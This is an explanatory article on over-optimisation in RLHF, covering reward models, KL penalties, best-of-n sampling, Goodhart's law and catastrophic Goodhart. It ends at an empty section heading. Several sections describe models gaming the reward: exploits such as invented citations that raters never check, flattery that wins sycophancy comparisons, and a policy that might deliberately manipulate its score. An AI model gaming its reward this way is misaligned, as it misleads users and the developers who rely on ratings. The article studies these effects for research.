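# Over-optimisation against noisy human approval signals in training language models

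## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. People compare or rate responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. This improves the responses at first, but with further training the score can keep rising while quality, meaning accuracy and usefulness to the reader, stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

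*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper on summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit, shows the method at its simplest. The researchers gave paid labellers a post with two short summaries of it and asked which was better. They collected about 65,000 of these choices, trained a model to predict them, and then trained a language model to write summaries that the first model would rank highly. They chose summarising partly because no simple formula captures what makes a summary good, so people have to judge the quality.

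The recipe soon spread to general assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. It now covers only part of training. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Human approval still matters for helpfulness, tone and style, where no such checker exists.

### From ratings to a score

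An approval signal is any expression of liking used in training, such as a comparison, a thumbs-up, a vote or a helpfulness rating. Comparisons are popular because people can find it hard to give consistent fine-grained marks on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found this in early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and tests on synthetic tasks suggested that little was lost by using comparisons instead.

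The predictor, or reward model, is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To connect this number to people's choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the chance that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend only on the gap between their scores:

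$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means even odds; a gap of one means the rater picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

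The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the response people chose two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below. In the second case, training adjusts the model's parameters to narrow the gap. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

A heart or a thumbs-up needs a different loss, because the user reacts to one response with no rival beside it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, worked with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press on a message and leave a heart. They labelled a response $s=1$ if it had received a heart and $s=0$ if it had not, then trained a yes/no classifier to estimate the probability $p$ of a heart by minimising the binary cross-entropy:

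$$\text{loss}=-\big[s\log p+(1-s)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team over-sampled the positive cases until they made up 10% of the one million training examples. A zero in this data usually means that the user gave no feedback. Someone who found an answer excellent and closed the app is counted the same as someone who found it useless, whereas a rater comparing two responses has to judge both.

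### Training against the score

The language model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Most early systems used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million responses.

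Developers need to know how far all this has moved the policy from its starting point, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw a response from the trained policy $\pi$, ask how many times likelier it is now than under the starting model $\pi_0$, take the logarithm, and average over many draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

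KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Two identical models are zero nats apart. If 1% of the starting model's responses fall in some set, a policy that gives only responses from that set, in the same relative proportions, is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, nats from the starting model.

The same ratio serves as a brake. Ziegler and colleagues, adapting earlier work on dialogue, trained their policy on a penalised reward:

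$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

On average the second term equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so each nat of divergence lowers the objective by $\beta$ points of reward. The penalty discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of response. It also keeps the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model was trained, where its predictions are most reliable. The optimal policy under this objective is $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If one response scores $\Delta$ points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times what it was under $\pi_0$. When $\beta$ is small, even modest differences in score can therefore change the policy's behaviour a lot.

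Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, rearranges this formula to compute the reward from the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. It then fits the policy directly to the comparisons with the logistic loss given earlier. This removes the separate reward model, but the policy is still trained to match the raters' verdicts.

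Best-of-n sampling needs no training of the policy at all. The starting model writes $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Place all possible responses on a line from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), spaced so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of $n$ draws then lands at point $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density is

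$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n=16$ this gives 1.84 nats and for $n=1000$ it gives 5.91, so about sixty times the sampling produces a little over three times the movement. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible for paragraph-length responses and moderate $n$. The formula is badly off for very short outputs. A model that answers yes or no with equal probability can move at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

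KL divergence is a useful measure of optimisation strength, meaning how far training or selection has pushed the outputs toward high scores, but only within one method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. KL also increases when a policy changes in ways unrelated to the reward. In the Reddit project, the final reinforcement-learning policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their starting models, compared with about 5.2 nats for picking the best of 512 samples.

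### Two errors between score and quality

A high score can fail to mean high quality for two separate reasons. The reward model may mispredict the raters, and the raters may misjudge quality. Put on one scale,

$$\text{score}=\text{quality}+\text{rating error}+\text{reward-model error}$$

where rating error is the raters' verdict minus quality, and reward-model error is the score minus the raters' verdict. Gao and colleagues draw the same line. Their own experiments concern only the mismatch between the reward model and its labels, and they name the mismatch between labels and what people really want as a second source of over-optimisation.

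In a clear example of reward-model error from the Reddit project, the larger reward model favoured length more than the raters did. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues encountered the other error a year earlier. Their summarising model learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred its summaries even to those written by people. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the team suspected that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had predicted the labellers' judgements correctly, but the judgements themselves were wrong. The team called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers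 who trained it, since a good result shows only that the training worked on those labellers.

More comparisons and a larger reward model reduce reward-model error. They do nothing about a mistake that the raters themselves keep making.

Rating error in turn has a random part and a systematic part. In the terms of *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), random error comes from ambiguous items and inconsistent judgement and pushes in no particular direction, while systematic error departs from the intended concept in a consistent, predictable way. Suppose $m$ raters share a bias $b$ and each adds independent noise with variance $v$. The expected squared error of their average is

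$$b^2+\frac{v}{m}$$

Recruiting more raters drives the second term toward zero and leaves the first untouched.

Combining labels from several people reduces noise, but only to a degree. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. If three labellers were each right 72% of the time and made their errors independently, their majority verdict would be right 81% of the time. The shortfall could come from mistakes the labellers shared, or from disagreement among the researchers, who agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset of the comparisons. The project mostly collected one label per comparison. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons averages out some of the noise even without repeated labels.

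Pooling ratings also preserves any bias the raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about biases that come from the condition raters are in when they judge, and gives the example of a small tilt that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. In Bradley–Terry terms, this is a score gap of 0.12. Under the penalised objective with $\beta=0.05$, the value in the Reddit project, the optimal policy would multiply the relative probability of the favoured response by $e^{0.12/0.05}$, or about 11. Two responses that started equally likely would end at roughly 92 to 8. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but it would still shift probability towards the favoured response.

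Simulations provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) corrupted a share of the ratings used to train a model that combines several automatic judges. The model still explained more than half the variance in preferences when 30% of the ratings contained random noise. It explained less than 40% when half the ratings were consistently biased, and also when half came from raters who used only a narrow range of the scale. Because the shares of corrupted ratings differ, these figures do not isolate the effect of bias.

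The general principle behind over-optimisation is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to collapse once governments relied on them for control. Writers on auditing and education later gave the law its familiar wording.

Over-optimisation is easily confused with overfitting, reward hacking and sycophancy. A reward model overfits when it fits its training comparisons but predicts new ones of the same kind badly. Over-optimisation can happen even when the reward model predicts new comparisons well, because the policy moves on to responses unlike any that raters saw. Reward hacking is the broader term for earning reward without achieving what the reward was for, and Gao and colleagues treat over-optimisation of a reward model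 as a special case. Sycophancy is a specific behaviour, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classes sycophancy as a form of reward hacking.

### When the raters choose themselves

Hired labellers work under supervision. In the Reddit project they went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers on the same items. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. This supervision gave them a chance to notice and correct bad habits.

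A community offers much less of that control. Community Notes, the programme on X in which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts, accepts whoever signs up as a rater and looks for approval from people who usually disagree. According to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), every comparable system relies on volunteer labour to some extent and lets contributors add notes to posts they happen to come across, though some platforms also solicit ratings through feeds and notifications. Selection also affects ratings from chatbot users. Han and colleagues observed that heart reactions cluster in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm goodbye, and that users seldom reward a refusal even when refusing is right.

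Some volunteers also rate far more than others. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that the most active 1% of Community Notes raters supply 23.1% of all ratings and the top 10% supply 61.5%. Even a large set of ratings may therefore reflect the opinions of relatively few people, and an active rater's biases recur across notes instead of averaging out. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that the most active raters were also the most prone to political bias, although it inferred their politics only from their ratings. Notes that depend on occasional raters are more exposed to random noise. The usual reward model makes these problems worse because it assumes that all raters share one set of preferences, so in a divided community its average can end up close to the views of those who rate most.

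The two groups of raters also have different stakes. The Reddit labellers were paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, and kept their jobs partly by agreeing with researchers who had studied the task. Community Notes raters are unpaid but can gain or lose standing. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes how, since September 2022, a rater's score has risen when a rating matches a note's eventual verdict and fallen when it does not, and newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. This may reward people for guessing what others will say. Both arrangements encourage agreement, but the labellers had to agree with researchers outside the pool of raters, while the volunteers have to agree with a verdict the pool itself produced. A volunteer who spots a mistake the community shares therefore loses standing by rating against it.

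## What theory predicts when ratings are an imperfect guide

The simplest model treats a response's rating as its quality plus a random error. The error may come from the raters, the reward model or both; the mathematics is the same. Suppose that quality $Q$ varies across responses according to a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the error $Z$ is also normal and unrelated to quality. A response with rating $r$ then has an expected quality of

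$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid r]=\mathbb{E}[Q]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(r-\mathbb{E}[Q]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and a response rated three points above average is typically 1.5 points better than average. The other 1.5 points are error. Because the fraction is always positive and below one, expected quality always rises with the rating, but more slowly.

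In best-of-n sampling, suppose each response's rating is the sum of its quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ratings then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best-rated of 16 responses raises the rating by an average of 2.50 points and quality by 1.25 points. Quality does improve, but a developer who looked only at ratings would think it had improved twice as much as it had.

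If four independent raters judged each response, the error variance would drop to 0.25, the fraction would rise to 0.8, and the gain in quality from 16 samples would rise to 1.58. Perfect ratings would give a gain of 1.77. Noise of this kind makes selection less efficient, but more selection still yields better responses. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the formula. Quality eventually fell in their simulations, so they reasoned that some other kind of error had to be involved.

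### A rare exploit

Now suppose that one response in a thousand is an exploit: its quality is −2, well below average, but it always gets the top rating. It might cite an impressive source that does not exist and that no rater looks up. Best-of-n sampling picks an exploit whenever at least one turns up among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. If $q_n$ is the expected quality under ordinary noise alone, expected quality becomes

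$$0.999^n\,q_n-2\,(1-0.999^n)$$

| Samples ($n$) | Rating, noise only | Quality, noise only | Chance of drawing an exploit | Quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −0.42 |

Quality peaks at about 1.43 when $n$ is near 70. By about $n=750$, the selected response is no better than one picked at random, even though the average rating rises throughout.

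Quality falls because selection makes exploits, which are bad but highly rated responses, go from rare to common. The noise cannot explain the decline, because it is the same with and without exploits. Before any selection, exploits lower average quality by only 0.002, and someone who read 100 random responses would have a 90% chance of seeing none of them.

The rarer the exploit, the later the decline comes. If one response in a million contained it, the chance of finding it in 1,000 samples would be only 0.1%. Reinforcement learning draws many more samples. A training run of a million responses, the length used in OpenAI's Reddit project, would include a one-in-a-thousand exploit about a thousand times even if the policy never changed. Training would also make the exploit more common, because it scores so well.

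### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Noise and exploits are two of several ways a score can stop tracking quality. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it. It affects every imperfect measure, but it is the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayes' rule gives the right discount, which for normal distributions is the fraction in the formula above.

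In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes responses into a range where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. This can happen because the measure was based on too narrow a range of cases or because the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. For reward models, Gao and colleagues use the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and the policy will keep adding words long after they stop helping. They thought extremal Goodhart was the main cause of the falling quality in their simulations. *Embedded Agency* notes that the change in behaviour often comes with little or no warning.

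Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Lengthening an answer without adding information raises its score but not its quality. Unlike the extremal case, this can happen at ordinary lengths.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The best-known example is a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In language-model training, the agent could be the policy itself, if it deliberately manipulated its score. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak to do that and warned that their results might not apply to more capable ones. When the ratings come from an open community, the agent could also be a group of raters who want certain content to win.

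These effects often occur together, and the boundaries between them can be disputed. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because under normally distributed noise a higher rating still indicates higher quality, however hard one selects.

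### Heavy-tailed errors

An exploit is an extreme case of a more general problem, in which errors are usually small but occasionally huge. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied measures whose error is independent of the goal. They found that how well such a measure tracks the goal among the highest-scoring options depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With normally distributed errors, the correlation among these options fades, but extremely slowly. If errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, so a higher score among these options indicates lower quality.

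Exponential errors lie on the border between these cases. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. Any rating above 1 must include some error. Beyond that point, a higher rating gives no further information about quality because the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that the chance of another 0.1 of error is the same however large the error already is. Expected quality therefore reaches 0.81 and stays there however high the rating goes.

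Expected quality can fall as ratings rise simply because some responses have more raters than others. Suppose half the responses have so many raters that their average rating has almost no error, while the other half have so few that the error variance is 9. Quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Expected quality is 0.88 at a rating of 1.6 but only 0.44 at a rating of 3, because almost all responses rated that highly come from the half with few raters, and their high ratings are mostly due to error. Every error in this example is normal and unrelated to quality, but mixing small and large errors gives the combined distribution a thicker tail. A community whose members rate whatever they come across will have this problem unless its scoring method discounts items with few ratings.

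Heavy-tailed errors can also defeat the KL penalty completely, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). An error $X$ is heavy-tailed in their sense if large values die away more slowly than under any exponential distribution:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

Their proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model but occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose the starting model's responses score above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, and the new policy gives such responses with probability $10/t$ but otherwise behaves the same. The average score then rises by at least 10 points, because $t \times 10/t = 10$. With $t=1{,}000$, the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15 nats. With $t=1{,}000{,}000$, it is only about 0.0003 nats, and the gain is still at least 10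 points. If the starting model's probability of scoring above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

A policy can therefore get an arbitrarily high score while its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero. If quality itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model has almost the same average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem assumes that the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the starting model, and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it normally does in RLHF. It does not require error and quality to be independent.

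The result shows which policies exist but doesn't predict which ones training will find. Kwa and colleagues say that under a fixed KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence will more likely grow together, and quality might still improve. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. When KL is limited, a policy can raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and may give up ordinary quality to stay within the limit.

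They also proved a reassuring counterpart. If error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises expected quality without limit. The formula for the optimal policy shows why. It weights each response by

$$e^{(Q+X)/\beta}=e^{Q/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$$

When the error $X$ is independent of quality, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ has the same average at every level of quality and cancels out, so quality shifts exactly as it would under perfect ratings, provided the averages are finite. The only drawback is that the policy moves further from the starting model than that shift requires. If quality and error are normal with equal variances, it moves twice as far in nats.

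Kwa and colleagues then looked at two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores for the written texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail.

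The team also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best one beat the chat model's average by only about 1.9 points, and the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model.

This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. But the researchers measured the tail of the reward, not of the error, and a light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. They could also search only a tiny part of the possible texts. Other approval signals may have different tails, particularly raw counts of votes or likes, which have no fixed maximum. A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart but not the rare exploit, which only needs to be rated above the alternatives.

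### Qualities the score leaves out

Quality can also fall because the score leaves something out, even if it has no random error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a world with several attributes that people care about and limited resources to spend on them. The score covers only some of these attributes. People always want more of each one, but once the resources are fully used, more of one means less of another.

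Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can raise the score by reducing that attribute a little and increasing a scored one in exchange.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

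Suppose the system starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As optimisation moves resources to revenue and engagement, the scored attributes, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. After that, the losses outweigh the gains. When revenue and engagement reach their maximum of 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, the total is 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the score has risen at every step.

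How bad the end state is depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large when two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions the decline occurs no matter which incomplete set of attributes the designers score or which algorithm does the optimising.

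The model applies readily to ratings. Raters can see at a glance whether an answer is clear, confident and friendly, but checking its accuracy takes time they may not have. If accuracy conflicts with these qualities, training will reduce accuracy to improve them. For example, a careful answer often contains caveats, which make it sound less confident.

That competition is the assumption most open to doubt. Knowledge that makes an answer more accurate can also make it clearer, and a rater who cannot verify a claim may still notice when an explanation makes no sense. The theorems also assume that optimisation continues to the end, but in the example, stopping early brings large gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose limiting the system's effect on omitted attributes and revising the score as conditions change.

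### When a bias in the comparisons grows

Sycophancy is a case where raters may actively reward the wrong thing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divided the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, and $p'$ the share after optimisation with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Their result is equivalent to

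$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}$$

where $r$ is the reward and the averages run over the starting model's responses. Sycophancy grows exactly when the last fraction is above one. If the starting model never agrees with false beliefs, $p$ is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses score higher on average. When it is strong, the highest scores dominate, because the exponential gives them far more weight. The two conditions can point in opposite directions. Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing responses score 0 except for one in a hundred, which flatters the user so skilfully that it scores 3. Corrections are far ahead on average. For a starting model that agrees 20% of the time, the optimal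 policy would agree:

| Penalty ($\beta$) | Share of responses that agree |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 28% |
| 0.2 | 98% |

Mild optimisation halves the rate of sycophancy, but strong optimisation makes almost every response sycophantic. The skilful flattery corresponds to the exploit in best-of-n sampling. A developer who tested only the mild setting would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

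Shapira and colleagues proved a similar result for best-of-n sampling, which increases agreement when agreeing responses are overrepresented near the top of the ranking. As $n$ grows, the chosen response tends to come from closer to the top.

They trace the bias to comparisons in which one response agrees and the other corrects. For each pair, the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response are $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the probability of that preference. If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model has unlimited data, the average of these log-odds over all such pairs equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. A positive average therefore means that weak optimisation will increase sycophancy.

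Agreeing responses can win more often than they lose and still have negative average log-odds of winning, so counting wins is not enough. If 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10%, whose flattery is blatant, win only 1%, agreement wins 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are −0.09, because log-odds give heavy defeats so much weight.

Such a bias may arise because raters like supportive answers or because they share the user's mistake. If they share the mistake, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, as happens when chatbot users rate their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

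The correction they propose is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}\right\}$$

In the example, the penalty is zero at $\beta=0.5$, 0.18 points at $\beta=0.4$ and 1.08 points at $\beta=0.2$. Training with this penalty produces the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary training among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model. When the penalty is needed, it returns agreement to the starting model's rate and no lower, so any sycophancy already in that model remains.

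A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. Even this requires a developer to know which beliefs are false and to have a reliable detector of agreement. The detector is an imperfect measure, and a policy trained against it may learn to endorse mistakes in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts.

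To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for instance that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar across the reward models, including the larger ones.

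They then applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a different language model. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than for the exact percentage. The model was told to support the user when writing the agreeing responses and to put accuracy first when writing the correcting ones. The two sets may therefore also have differed in tone or length, and the reward models may have been responding partly to that. The researchers did not test their correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, which found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling.

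### Premises that could fail in practice

The reassuring results all assume that rating error is independent of response quality, which is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Raters detect some kinds of bad response more easily than others, and if they overrate the kinds they miss, their error is not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues believe this dependence explains why Gao's team saw quality fall even though open reward models appear to have light-tailed scores.

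Selecting highly rated responses can fail to improve quality even when rating errors average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all others are rated perfectly. Nearly all responses above a very high rating then come from the middling group, because large positive errors are much more common than exceptional quality. These responses have a quality of 1 at best, although better ones exist and are rated accurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which very large errors are most common among the worst responses. Expected quality can then fall without limit as selection tightens, even though errors still average zero at every level of quality.

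The Bradley–Terry model is another weak point, because no single set of scores may fit the combined preferences of a divided community. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four responses in which the average log-odds favour agreement, at 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives agreeing responses a slightly lower average score. They also proved that a bias carries through to the reward model if it exceeds a bound set by how badly the model fits, but the direction of a weaker bias is much harder to predict.

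Most of the formulas also describe the best possible policy under a given reward, which real training only approximates. A short run may never sample an exploit that the optimal policy would use constantly, but a run that samples one early may reinforce it long before the KL divergence is large enough to cause concern. The best-of-n formulas avoid this problem because they describe the sampling procedure exactly.

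In the models, people's preferences stay fixed while the policy changes. But raters may learn to recognise a trick that fooled them at first, which would lower the reward for it. They may also become used to what they are shown. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple recommendation system whose suggestions gradually altered its user's tastes, and found that even there, optimising the measure could become harmful. They argue that tests on a fixed set of past data cannot detect this, because the data do not change in response to the system.

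## Experiments with simulated raters

To find where quality peaks, researchers have to measure it at many points during training, which takes many human judgements. If one version of a model beats another in 53% of comparisons, it takes about 1,100 judgements to distinguish this from a tie with reasonable confidence. Measuring 20 such points for each of ten reward models would take 220,000 judgements, more than three times the number OpenAI collected for its Reddit project. Most studies of over-optimisation therefore replace the human raters with another model, which can judge any number of responses cheaply and by the same standard.

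### A large reward model in place of people

Later experiments followed a design that Gao and colleagues used in 2022. In place of human raters, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's choices. These proxies stood in for ordinary reward models. The team then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

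The proxy score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The change in gold score closely followed one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ reflects how fast the score improves at first, and $b$ reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The second formula fails at the very start of training, where its slope would be infinite.

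Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak comes at

$$d=\frac{a}{2b}$$

and the gain there is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak comes at

$$\log d=\frac{a}{b}-1$$

and the gain there is $b$ times the peak's value of $d$.

These formulas also give the cost of missing the peak. At $c$ times the best distance, best-of-n sampling keeps a share $c(2-c)$ of the peak gain and reinforcement learning keeps $c(1-\log c)$, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$:

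| Distance $d$, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 75% | 89% |
| Twice | 0% | 61% |

Best-of-n looks riskier in this table, but doubling $d$ takes far more samples. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gold score peaks at about 147 samples. Using ten times as many would lose only 6% of the gain, and losing all of it would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning increases $d$ much faster. In the experiments without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. Stopping halfway to the optimum would then lose 15% of the gain, while training twice as long as the optimum would lose 39% and training 2.7 times as long would lose all of it.

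The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, and the new gold scores were close to the formula's prediction. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest. This was an easier test, because they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose the formula.

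### What moves the peak

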